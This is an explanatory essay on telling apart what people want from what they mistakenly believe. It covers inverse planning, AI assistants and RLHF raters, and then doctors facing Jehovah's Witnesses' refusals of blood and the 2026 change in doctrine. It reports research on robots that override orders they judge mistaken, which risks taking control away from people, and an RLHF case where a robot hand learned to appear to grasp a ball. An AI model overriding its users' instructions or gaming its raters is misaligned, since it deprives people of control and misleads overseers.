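1. The walker has a belief about each restaurant, such as a 0.9 probability that the Noodle Shop is open, and updates it by Bayes' rule on seeing the shop.
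2. The walker also has a utility for eating at each restaurant.
3. The walker works out the expected utility $EU(a)$ of each possible move $a$ from these beliefs, whether or not they are true, and chooses it with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha EU(a)}$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the moves are random. If it is very large, the walker almost always makes the best-looking move.
4. The walker may give too much weight to immediate rewards, and so give in to a doughnut on the way to a healthier lunch.

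The method then reverses this process, which is why researchers call it *inverse planning*. Let $\theta$ be one complete combination of beliefs, utilities, impatience and randomness. The computer calculates how likely each combination makes the observed walk, and multiplies that by how plausible the combination was to begin with:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{walk}) \propto P(\text{walk} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

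In one case, a walker takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe although a shorter one is available. The Noodle Shop is closed, but she may not know that. She may be avoiding the Donut Store on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. The table uses invented numbers, leaves out temptation and gives each row a starting probability of 25%.

| Favourite food | Thinks the Noodle Shop is open? | Chance of taking this route | Probability after seeing the route |
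|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | Yes | 0.8 | 73% |
| Noodles | No | 0.1 | 9% |
| The cafe's | Yes | 0.1 | 9% |
| The cafe's | No | 0.1 | 9% |

The computer can conclude that she probably both likes noodles and wrongly believes the shop is open. If it had assumed that she knew the shop was closed, it could not have learned from her route whether she likes noodles. But the conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. If only 5% of walkers think the shop is open, the probability in the first row falls from 73% to 17%.

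Evans and colleagues compared the method with human judgement. When they asked 71 people to explain similar walks, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences did better than those based on temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the cafe, and 54% of the judges agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

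This shows that the model's guesses roughly match people's, but not that either are correct, since there was no real walker to ask. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human guesses. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) still describes inverse planning as a standard account of how people infer one another's mental states.

### Landing on the moon

Knowing what someone wants makes it much easier to find out what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this to study people's mistakes about how a machine responds to its controls. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers knew where each player was supposed to land, so they could look for the game physics that would have made sense of the player's moves.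 The players flew as though the game ran more slowly than it did, and they often crashed.

The researchers then used this estimate to help the players. When a player fired a thruster, the software worked out where the player expected the craft to go and fired the thruster that would take it there. The players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

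Their agreement that they intuitively understood the game's physics also rose, from 4.58 to 6.00, but the software had made the spacecraft behave more as they expected rather than correcting their beliefs. Similarly, Fred's friend could move the diamond into the box Fred asked for. This suits a game, but a pilot who learned to fly this way would be in trouble if the software failed.

The method depends on knowing the person's goals. With only one landing site, a player's moves would also fit the absurd belief that every thruster leads straight to it, so the researchers used nine sites. They say the method could in principle work with unknown goals, but that the person's beliefs are then usually too hard to infer.

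### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to infer what the person wants, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a *reward function* $R$, which is what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns her wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases, false beliefs and limits. Let $\pi$ be everything she would do. A planner and reward function fit her when $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function fits her when paired with some planner, so they ask which pair is simplest, meaning which one the shortest computer program could produce.

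Running a planner on its reward function produces $\pi$, so no planner-reward pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$. But some ridiculous pairs are hardly more complicated than $\pi$. For example, she may want nothing and happen to do $\pi$, or she may be perfectly rational and want, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. A sensible pair has to contain more information, such as how far each bias takes her from what she wants, so the simplest explanations are likely to be ridiculous.

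Favoring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a want from its opposite. A patient who wants to recover and is good at getting what he wants behaves identically to one who wants to stay ill and reliably does the opposite of what would keep him ill. The program needed to describe the second patient is only slightly longer.

The argument that sensible pairs are complicated is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. A strange enough programming language could also make the sensible pair the shortest. But the problem of opposites does not depend on the conjecture.

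Their poker example is the closest to the case of Carla and Dev. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand, based on his confidence. These wants are opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with the matching belief. An observer could tell them apart by looking at how Alice decides, or by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

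Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they go wrong, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. For example, the modest assumption that patients with colds usually want to get well is enough to make the false belief about antibiotics by far the best explanation of many requests for them.

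### When a want looks like a mistake

A machine that has made its best guess must still decide whether to act on it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person cares about, then does whatever is best on that estimate, even if it differs from the latest order. They proved that, if the robot's model of the person is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are right.

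This advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a travel assistant considers only time and price. A man asks for a train that takes five hours and costs £60, when another takes three hours and costs £50. The assistant treats the request as a mistake and books the faster train, but the man wanted the slower one for its view of the sea. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with such a gap in its model could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Including irrelevant considerations did much less harm, so they recommend including too many rather than too few.

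They also suggest a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and tests whether *any* tastes in its model would make each order the best choice. If too many orders fail, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. The man's request would fail, assuming that nobody likes delay or expense for its own sake, but so would a request from someone who wrongly believed that the five-hour train was the fast one. The check can detect that something is missing, but not whether it is a want or a false belief.

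The robot also needs the right model of how the person makes mistakes. In the simulations, the person's mistakes are random and tend to average out over many orders, but mistakes caused by false beliefs don't. If a robot treats all mistakes as random, a patient who asks for antibiotics with every cold gives it more and more evidence that he values antibiotics. The problem may shrink if the patient learns from experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer what people want while they are still learning to act well, and proves that some methods work in some settings and that in others no guarantee is possible.

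Armstrong and Mindermann see a "darker side" to the case for disobedience, because a robot that served people's preferences best would take control away from them whenever they were irrational. They admit that their formal model does not yet include anything like self-determination. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) adds that machines can be wrong too, so people should sometimes reject a machine's refusal.

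### Rating what did not happen

False beliefs also affect how developers train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a system's behaviour, and developers train the system to earn high ratings. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and their approval trained the system to put the hand there instead of grasping the ball.

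Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the rater *believed* had happened. If the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, the system should learn that grasping is good. In their model, the rating of a video $o$ is

$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_{f} b_o(f)\,r(f)$$

where $b_o(f)$ is how far the rater believes feature $f$ is present and $r(f)$ is how much the rater likes it. If a rater believes that every video shows both a grasp and a gentle touch, the ratings cannot reveal which of them matters. They can if the rater's beliefs vary enough, for instance because some videos seem to show a grasp without a gentle touch. Lang and Forré prove when this ambiguity disappears, but someone still has to know what the rater believes. They suggest using large AI models to estimate it, which they had not yet tested.

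Raters can also be wrong about what a system can do. Whether a short but dangerous path seems sensible, for example, depends on whether the rater thinks the robot can handle it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed the preferences they gave as feedback. Correcting a rater's belief may be simpler than modelling it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulation of the consequences of an AI's advice before they judge the advice, and argues that this generally brings the system closer to what they want. An inaccurate simulation would give raters a new false belief.

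Even a good model of raters' beliefs may not be enough, since some of their answers may not express a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### What language models add

Language models can supply many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought necessary, because they have learned from vast amounts of writing about people's desires and mistakes. One approach is to use a language model for part of inverse planning. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), the model estimates how likely a person with a given goal and belief would be to act as they did.

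*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 390 scenarios, written with the help of an AI model, in which a user's request rests on a false belief. In one, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were stock concentrate. A weaker model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch, while GPT-5 identified the cook's misunderstanding. The table gives average scores out of 100 for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

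| What the model had to work with | Identifying the belief | Solving the user's problem |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with separate questions about the belief and the solution | 46 | 24 |
| The request, with an instruction to infer the user's belief and background first | 55 | 37 |
| The same instruction and ten turns of conversation | 69 | 68 |

The instruction helped most of the models, though Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with it on questions about personal preferences. Giving models a different user's belief and background made their solutions worse on average, which suggests they were using the information and not just thinking for longer. The conversation helped even more, but it may also have contained clues about the problem.

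The scenarios have a correct answer because their writers invented the belief first. With real users, a model has to guess the belief, and models often guess wrong even on written test cases. In *XYBench* (2026), which uses questions such as how to extract data with an unsuitable tool, the best models scored 60–63% on identifying the misconception, below the human reference answers. A model that relies on what people usually believe can also misjudge an unusual person, such as a patient who knows that an antibiotic won't help a cold and wants it anyway.

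### Evidence that separates the two

The simplest extra evidence is what the person says they believe. If Carla puts her chance of winning at 0.9, the prize must be worth 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 to her. Her estimate doesn't have to be exact. If she said 0.8, the value would be about 11, still far from Dev's 18. People may be better at reporting how likely they think something is than at explaining why they want it, but they sometimes misstate their beliefs too, for example out of loyalty to a group.

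A machine can also ask what the person is trying to achieve. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model questions a user who is mistaken about what a robot can do, to find out the user's real goals. But another language model plays the user, and real people may be less patient with unlimited questions.

Comparing people's choices before and after they learn the facts, as economists did with light bulbs, provides evidence that does not depend on how people describe themselves. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains that this can work because, as in Jeffrey's model, new information changes people's beliefs but not their utilities. Suppose Carla and Dev both value a gamble at 9, then learn that the chance of winning is 0.5. If the gamble is now worth 5 to Carla and still 9 to Dev, the prize must be worth 10 to her and 18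 to him. Dividing 9 by each of these values shows that Carla originally believed the chance of winning was 0.9 and Dev believed it was 0.5.

This assumes that they accept the information and that learning it does not change how much they want the prize. If Carla thought the new odds were a trick, she would keep valuing the gamble at 9, and the machine could not tell her apart from Dev. The machine should ask her again what she thinks her chances are before concluding that she wants the prize that much.

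## Should doctors override a refusal of treatment that rests on a religious belief?

Carla, who overrated her chance of winning a gamble, could check her belief by looking up the odds. A doctor has no comparable way to check the belief of a patient who refuses a blood transfusion because she thinks God forbids it. Most of the debate about such refusals concerns Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination with over nine million members. *Orthopaedic Trauma Management in the Jehovah's Witness Population* dates their ban on transfusions to 1945, when the denomination's magazine, *The Watchtower*, justified it by the Bible's commands against eating blood. Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, cites an estimate that roughly a thousand Witnesses die each year because they refuse blood.

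In September 2026, the denomination's leaders lifted most of the ban on accepting blood. Some patients who refuse blood because they think their religion forbids it are now wrong about what it teaches, and a doctor can tell them so.

### What a refusal may rest on

Suppose Miriam, a Witness, needs an operation and refuses donated red blood cells. She might give any of these reasons:

| Miriam's reason | Kind of belief | What could show that it is false |
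|---|---|---|
| "The blood will probably give me HIV" | Medical fact | Infection rates for screened blood |
| "My religion forbids red cells" | Fact about what her religion teaches | The denomination's published rules |
| "God will deny me eternal life if I accept blood" | Theological claim | Nothing her doctor can produce |

A doctor can correct the belief about HIV with figures, and the belief about the denomination's rules with a web page. But "my religion forbids it" can also mean that the Bible forbids it, whatever the denomination's rules are. Historians can explain what "abstain from blood" probably meant to its first readers, but that doesn't settle whether God wants Miriam to refuse a transfusion.

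Correcting a medical belief may make no difference if Miriam also holds the theological one. Witnesses have published medical arguments against transfusion too, but Bock (2012), in *Medically Valid Religious Beliefs*, considers these secondary to the biblical commands. Suppose Miriam's chance of surviving the operation is 0.6 without blood and 0.95 with it, and she values surviving at 100 and eternal life at 1,000,000. In this life, the blood is worth 0.35 × 100 = 35 to her. If $c$ is the probability she gives to losing eternal life by accepting it, she does better to refuse whenever

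$$c \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 35$$

This holds if $c$ is more than about 1 in 29,000, so she can have serious doubts and still refuse. If she had wrongly put her chance of surviving without blood at 0.9, learning the true figure would raise the value of the blood from 5 to 35, still far too little to change her mind.

### Do believers treat doctrine as fact?

On Williams's theory, Miriam has no reason to refuse blood if her only aim in refusing is to gain eternal life and refusing does not help her gain it. This assumes that she believes the doctrine in the same way she believes ordinary facts, such as that the hospital has a car park. Van Leeuwen (2014) argues in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* that religious people often hold doctrines with a different attitude, which he calls *religious credence*.

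He argues that factual beliefs guide people's behaviour in every setting, inform their other thinking, and change in response to contrary evidence. WGBH (2014) gives the example of children who pretend that a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie but know not to bite it. Someone who imagines keeping a cat on Pluto will still assume that the cat needs food. Religious credences mainly guide people in religious settings. Believers can elaborate on them freely, and revise them more readily on the word of special authorities, such as prophets or church leaders, than in response to evidence. A study of the Vezo of Madagascar supports this view. Villagers were more likely to say that a dead man still had thoughts and feelings if they had heard about his tomb than if they had heard about his death in hospital.

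Levy replies in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* that beliefs about ordinary matters also depend on context, and that supernatural beliefs often guide everyday behaviour. For example, people who studied evolution at college often reason about nature in ways that do not fit the theory. Levy (2017) suggests that the important factor is how easily the mind processes a claim, which depends partly on how hard the claim is to imagine and how closely it is tied to the person's view of themselves. Van Leeuwen answers in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* that this explanation does not fit much of the research. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that some people hold doctrines in the way he describes. But it points out that others are "true believers", who have a single picture of the world with God in it, and that the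 book has no systematic evidence about how common each group is.

Witnesses who die because they refuse blood seem to really believe the doctrine, since they act on it in a hospital and even when it will kill them. Van Leeuwen could reply that, for a Witness, any decision about blood is a religious occasion, even in a hospital. If he is right about Miriam, refusing may be her way of being faithful and not a means to a further end, much as marrying in a particular village church was one couple's way of honouring the bride's grandparents. A doctor then could not offer her another means to the same end. If Levy is right, her refusal may be an ordinary means to an end, but the doctor still has no evidence against the belief behind it.

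### Must consent rest on rational beliefs?

Some philosophers think that whether Miriam holds her belief rationally matters more than whether it is true. Savulescu and Momeyer, in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, start from the usual reason for informing patients, which is to respect their autonomy. They argue that information serves autonomy by helping people hold true beliefs, and that it helps only if people reason well about it. Doctors should therefore care about how patients reason as well as what they know. An autonomous choice need not be rational, but it should rest on rational beliefs.

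They think the Witnesses' beliefs about blood fail this test in two ways. First, the beliefs do not respond to evidence, because Witnesses read the Bible too literally and ignore its historical context. Second, the beliefs are inconsistent, because Christians drink wine as the blood of Jesus and St Paul told believers to live by faith and not as slaves to the law.

Savulescu and Momeyer want doctors to help Jehovah's Witnesses deliberate and not "abandon their patients to irrationality", but they do not conclude that doctors may transfuse them by force. A patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous still has a claim against interference with her body, and forced treatment can be harrowing.

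Bock has good answers to the charge of inconsistency. Witnesses regard communion wine as a symbol, so they do not think they are drinking blood. Paul was warning Christians not to rely on old Jewish customs such as circumcision, and he himself passed on the instruction to abstain from blood. On evidence, Bock argues that people can defer to an authority and still be autonomous, as students do with experts, provided they understand why they are deferring. He also doubts that any evidence could change a Witness's mind unless it came from the afterlife or from God.

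Bock is less convincing when he argues that Witnesses test their beliefs, citing as evidence that some Witnesses have defended the blood doctrine in a leading medical ethics journal. People can defend a belief in public without being willing to give it up. Bock himself says that a religion is not rational if it expels members for discussing their beliefs with outsiders, and he cites the neurologist Osamu Muramoto's claim that the Witnesses do this.

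But Bock's case against a rationality requirement does not depend on the Witnesses being rational. Doctors routinely let competent patients act on poor reasoning, as when someone who dislikes taking medicine tries an alternative therapy first. If every patient had to test their beliefs against opposing views, few would qualify as autonomous. Doctors also have no training in judging theology. These are good reasons not to make rationality a condition of consent, but a doctor can still help a patient think.

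### Are religious reasons special?

Wreen (1991), in *Autonomy, religious values, and refusal of lifesaving medical treatment*, argues that autonomy alone does not explain why doctors should honour Miriam's refusal. Wreen imagines a rational adult who refuses life-saving treatment because of a personal value concerning red objects, and thinks many people would hesitate to let him die, even though his choice is as autonomous as Miriam's. Appealing to his rights to privacy and bodily integrity does not remove the doubt, but appealing to religious freedom does in Miriam's case. Wreen thinks this is because people understand who they are and what their lives mean through their religion, so overriding a religious refusal fails to respect the person "at the deepest level".

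Bock reports Savulescu's objection that this discriminates against atheists. Robert Orr and Leigh Genesen, who had defended a view like Wreen's, responded by widening their definition of religion to include atheism and other worldviews. That meets the objection but changes the argument. If the strength of a claim depends on how central the commitment is to someone's life, a lifelong pacifist may have a stronger claim than a Witness who joined last month and seldom attends. The man with the red objects may also have a strong claim if he has built his life around them.

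English law does not give religion this special role. In *Re T* (1992), the judge Lord Donaldson said that a competent adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Sheather (2012), in *Autonomy and the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment*, thinks this sounds more like a right to be left alone than a right to govern oneself, since a person who gives up their life for no reason is not really governing it. He was writing about a young Jehovah's Witness who died in a sickle cell crisis after refusing blood. An independent doctor had confirmed that the man had capacity and was choosing freely, despite concerns that his mother was influencing him.

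### What the courts examine

Courts mostly avoid judging whether a patient's religion is true or reasonable. They look at whether she can decide, whether the decision is her own, and exactly what she has refused. In English law, a patient has decision-making capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a decision. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of her mind or brain makes her unable to do one of these things, and a religious upbringing does not count as an impairment.

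In *Re T*, the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to set a refusal aside. T was pregnant and had been in a car crash. She was not a Jehovah's Witness, but her mother was, and T refused blood after spending time alone with her. Staff had told T that there were alternatives to transfusion and that she would probably not need one. When she became critically ill after a caesarean, the judges found that her refusal did not bind the doctors, because of her mother's influence, her condition and the misleading reassurance. Part of the problem was a false medical belief, which the staff could have corrected while she was well enough to listen.

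Bernice Brooks, by contrast, a Witness in Illinois, had made it clear to her doctors that she would not accept blood. A court appointed a conservator, who consented for her, and doctors gave her a transfusion. In *In re Brooks' Estate* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the order. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) describes the case as an important statement that doctors cannot override a competent adult's religious refusal just because they believe treatment would save her life. Doctors who do so can face serious penalties. Bolcato, Shander and colleagues (2021), in *Physician autonomy and patient rights*, discuss an Italian doctor whom a court convicted of violent assault in 2018 for ordering a transfusion that a patient had refused on religious grounds. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2020.

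Faith and delusion can be hard to separate. In *In re Milton* (1987), the Ohio Supreme Court considered a psychiatric patient who refused cancer treatment because she believed in spiritual healing. She also believed, falsely, that she was married to a well-known faith healer. The court held that the state could not force treatment on a legally competent adult against her religious beliefs, and that her faith in spiritual healing did not depend on the delusion about her marriage. One way to test this would have been to ask whether she would still trust in spiritual healing if the healer were not her husband. Her refusal would have depended on the delusion if she expected a cure only because she thought a husband would surely heal his wife.

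In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights examined how doctors and judges establish a patient's wishes. Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, had refused transfusions in writing before an ambulance took her to a hospital in Madrid with internal bleeding. While she was on the way, doctors there told a judge that she was refusing all treatment, and the judge authorised whatever treatment would save her life. She was conscious when she arrived, but nobody told her about the order, and she received red blood cells during surgery. The court unanimously found that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion, because the judge had acted on incomplete and incorrect information and nobody had properly examined whether she could decide for herself. But the court also said that if reasonable efforts fail to establish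 that a patient really refuses life-saving treatment, the duty to protect the patient's life should prevail.

### Children, and a transfusion without sin

American courts treat children differently because of *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a child labour case. According to Bioethics Today, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Sarah Prince, a Witness whose nine-year-old niece had helped her distribute religious literature. The court wrote that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of children too young to choose for themselves. Later courts applied this reasoning to transfusions. In San Diego, social workers obtained emergency orders for Angelica Niebla when she was 12 and again when she was 15, and a federal appeals court rejected her family's constitutional claims in 1992.

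It is hard to justify applying the age limit in every case. Bock describes Joy, a 13-year-old Jehovah's Witness who explains her reasons for refusing blood clearly and intelligently without her parents in the room. She may understand the doctrine as well as many adults do. But she has had little chance to question the faith she grew up in, and she will never have that chance if she dies.

Bock also bases an argument for transfusing children on the Witnesses' own beliefs. They think God will forgive someone who receives blood by force, so a forced transfusion protects the child's life on earth without endangering eternal life. Some Witness parents are also reportedly relieved when a court takes the decision away from them. *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment* reports that Witnesses do not count a forced transfusion as the patient's sin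 and do not reject or stigmatise transfused children.

But the same argument seems to apply to adults. Suppose Miriam wants to survive and to keep her place in heaven. If she refuses a blood transfusion and the doctors respect that, she has a 0.6 chance of surviving. If they force it on her, she has a 0.95 chance and, by her own beliefs, loses nothing in the next life. This is close to an ideal case for weak paternalists, who would interfere with people's means but not their ends.

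The argument assumes that Miriam cares only about survival and salvation. She may also want no one else's blood in her body, or want doctors to take her at her word. The doctor can find out by asking how she would feel if a court ordered the transfusion. In a 1964 case in Washington, D.C., a Jehovah's Witness called Jessie Jones seemed to tell the judge at her bedside that a transfusion would not be her responsibility if he ordered it, and he took this into account when he authorised one. If Miriam says she would still object, the doctor learns that forcing blood on her would defeat something else she wants.

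### Challenging the belief without forcing treatment

In *Bioethics of the refusal of blood by Jehovah's Witnesses*, Muramoto proposes that doctors question the blood doctrine itself. Many doctors feel they must comply without comment once a patient mentions religion. Muramoto wants them to meet the patient confidentially, ask questions that offer a new perspective without applying pressure, and then honour the patient's decision. He calls this "rational non-interventional paternalism", although only asking questions is barely paternalistic. He expects this approach to change the minds of some Witnesses, but not all.

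He stresses confidentiality because Witnesses have had reason to fear each other's disapproval. From 1961, the denomination expelled members who accepted blood and did not repent. In 2000 it stopped taking action against them, although it regarded a member who willingly accepted blood without regret as having left. A patient might refuse blood mainly to avoid losing her family and friends. That reason need not involve a false belief, but she can give it only if nobody from her congregation is listening. Donald Ridley, a Witness who replied to Muramoto, argued that people who freely join an organisation cannot reject its rules and expect to remain in good standing. That may be fair to the organisation, but it does not show that every member who refuses blood agrees with the rule.

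*Between Autonomy and Paternalism*, a study of nurses' attitudes, reports the objection that a patient's decision is not wrong just because the patient's values clash with the doctor's. The objection applies more to some of Muramoto's questions than to others. A doctor who asks "Do you know which treatments your religion leaves to you?" may correct a simple mistake. One who asks "Do you really think God would want this?" is arguing theology with a patient who depends on the doctor for care and cannot easily leave. It would be cruel to begin such a conversation with someone who is bleeding to death. Muramoto's proposal works best some weeks before a planned operation, when the patient can go home and think.

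### When the rule changed

Jehovah's Witnesses changed their position on blood twice in 2026. *Reconsidering blood refusal* (Glover, Adkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March the Governing Body, which leads the denomination, let members decide for themselves whether doctors may remove, store and later return their own blood. On 18 September it extended this choice to red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets from other people. The announcement, Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, says that the refusal of whole blood is unchanged. The title of Humanists UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses to allow almost all blood transfusions* (2026) describes medical practice fairly, since hospitals usually transfuse components and seldom whole blood. But the Governing Body left the decision about components to each member's conscience, without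 telling members to accept them.

What this means for Miriam depends on what her refusal was for.

| Why Miriam refused red cells | After 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| To obey the denomination's rule | The rule no longer requires it, so this reason disappears |
| To obey God, as the Governing Body interprets the Bible | She has to decide for herself what God wants |
| To obey the Bible as she reads it | Nothing changes |
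| To keep her place in the congregation | The risk should be lower, though some members may still disapprove |

If she refuses because of the rule and has not heard that it changed, she has a false belief about what her religion teaches. Her doctor should tell her, show her the announcement and ask what she wants now. The doctor should not tell her that she has no reason to refuse red cells now that she is free to accept them, because the announcement leaves that judgement to her.

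The change may also help settle how Witnesses hold the doctrine. Bock thought only evidence from God or the afterlife could change their minds, but a press release may be enough for some of them. Van Leeuwen could see this as a credence giving way to a special authority. Levy (2024) argues in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that testimony from sources people trust can justify beliefs that look bizarre to outsiders. On that view, a Witness who changes her mind is doing what anyone does when an expert they trust corrects an earlier statement. It would help to know whether Witnesses who accept the new position think the old one was a mistake or simply follow whichever is in force.

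### Were the earlier refusals mistakes?

A Jehovah's Witness might have died in August 2026 after refusing red cells. The Jehovah's Witnesses say that decisions about blood fractions and a patient's own blood are a matter of conscience because the Bible does not comment on them, and that the same reasoning now covers the four main components of blood, including red cells. The Bible did not change between August and September, so if this reasoning is right, and he refused because he thought the Bible forbade red cells, he died because of a mistake about the Bible. The Witnesses do not say this in their announcement, and they describe the change as an "adjustment".

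In August, his doctors knew no more than he did about what God wants, and probably less about what his religion taught, which counts against overriding his refusal. They were sure only that he needed blood, which he did not dispute. Feinberg would sometimes let others restrain a person who disbelieves a warning, but only if they were nearly certain of the danger that the person denies. The doctors had no such certainty about the doctrine. If the man refused in order to obey the rule then in force, he was not mistaken, just as a driver who keeps to a speed limit is not mistaken if the council raises it a month later.

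The change gives more support to Muramoto. Dissident Witnesses had been questioning the doctrine for decades, so a doctor could have told the man that some members of his faith disagreed with the ban. He might have been unmoved, because the dissidents lacked the Governing Body's authority, but he could have considered their arguments.

### Documents signed before the change

Many Witnesses carry a signed document refusing blood in case they are unconscious when they need it. Suppose Miriam signed one in 2023 that rules out red cells and arrives at a hospital unconscious in December 2026. The document proves what she wanted in 2023 but may not show whether she was following the rule or her own conscience.

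Glover and colleagues advise doctors to confirm patients' current wishes directly and not infer them from earlier refusals, especially if a patient may later lose capacity. They were writing about the March change, but their advice is even more important after September, because many more patients may need donated red cells than can store their own blood in advance. It is too late to ask Miriam, but her doctors can still look for a newer document, contact anyone she has appointed to decide for her, and ask her family whether she had discussed the announcement.

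Under English law, an advance refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen that the person did not anticipate and that would have affected the decision. A change in the teaching behind the refusal could well be such a circumstance. In 2003, an English judge held that a young woman's written refusal of blood had lapsed because it rested entirely on her faith as a Jehovah's Witness, which she had given up after becoming engaged to a Muslim. Miriam has not given up her faith, so her case is less clear.

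If Miriam's document says only that she refuses red cells "as one of Jehovah's Witnesses", and nobody knows what she thought of the change, the doctors have reason for doubt. *Pindo Mulla* would then favour saving her life with red cells, though not with whole blood, which her religion still forbids. If the document says that she refuses red cells because of her own reading of the Bible, whatever her congregation decides, the new teaching gives the doctors no reason to set it aside. The doubt should also shrink with time. If she signs a new refusal in 2027, after hearing about the change, her doctors can no longer assume she was only following the old rule.

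## Which disputed claims may an AI treat as false?

Miriam's doctors cannot check what God thinks about blood, so they have no grounds for telling her she is wrong. People can check many other beliefs behind requests, but they often disagree about what the evidence shows. Suppose a father asks an AI assistant to help him get his daughter exempted from her school's measles vaccine requirement because he believes the vaccine causes autism. Many people share his belief, and since November 2025 a page on a US government website has seemed to support it. An economist can sometimes judge a bet without deciding which side is right, but the assistant has to decide whether to tell the father he is mistaken.

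### Four kinds of dispute

| Who disagrees | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardly anyone | Whether petrol is poisonous |
| Much of the public, but not the experts | Whether vaccines cause autism |
| The experts | Whether graded exercise helps people with chronic fatigue syndrome |
| Believers and unbelievers, with no test to settle it | Whether God forbids blood transfusions |

The philosopher of education Emily Robertson sorts disputes in a similar way. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, she distinguishes disagreements between experts and the public from disagreements only among experts, which few other people care much about. She calls it "maximum controversy" when experts disagree about something the public also cares about.

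People can be widely mistaken about a fact without it being disputed. Most people don't know that antibiotics are useless against viruses, but no movement insists that they work. The claim that vaccines cause autism does have such a movement, although few people firmly believe it. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* reports that by April 2025, 63% of American adults had heard that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Fewer than 5% called this "definitely true", and most thought it "probably true" or "probably false". An assistant that corrects this belief will therefore usually be talking to someone who is unsure.

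Experts disagree about graded exercise therapy, in which patients with chronic fatigue syndrome (also called ME/CFS) increase their activity in fixed steps. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises against it, while the German institute IQWiG views it more favourably. *ARCagent* (2026) describes an AI system that reports both positions when someone asks "can I exercise with ME/CFS". But when someone asks about pacing, which means staying within one's energy limits, the system just gives the advice, because the guidelines agree on it.

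Many disagreements between official sources are small. *MAM-AI* (2026) reports 16 conflicts in the medical library of an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. One handbook recommends repeating emergency contraception if the woman vomits within three hours, whereas the World Health Organization says two. A nurse who follows either source is not mistaken, so the assistant has nothing to correct. The developers consider it "still unsolved" whether the assistant should prefer the local protocol, show both or flag the conflict.

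### What teachers may teach as settled

Teachers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A teacher can try to get pupils to believe a claim, or set out several views and leave the question open. Philosophers of education have proposed three main criteria for choosing between the two.

Under the *behavioural criterion*, a question is controversial if people in fact disagree about it. This is easy to apply, but it would make the Holocaust controversial because a few people deny it happened. Requiring more dissenters doesn't help much, since an industry or a government can pay for dissent. The criterion suits an AI even less, because every correction starts with a disagreement between the assistant and the user, and an assistant that treated all disagreement as controversy could never correct anyone.

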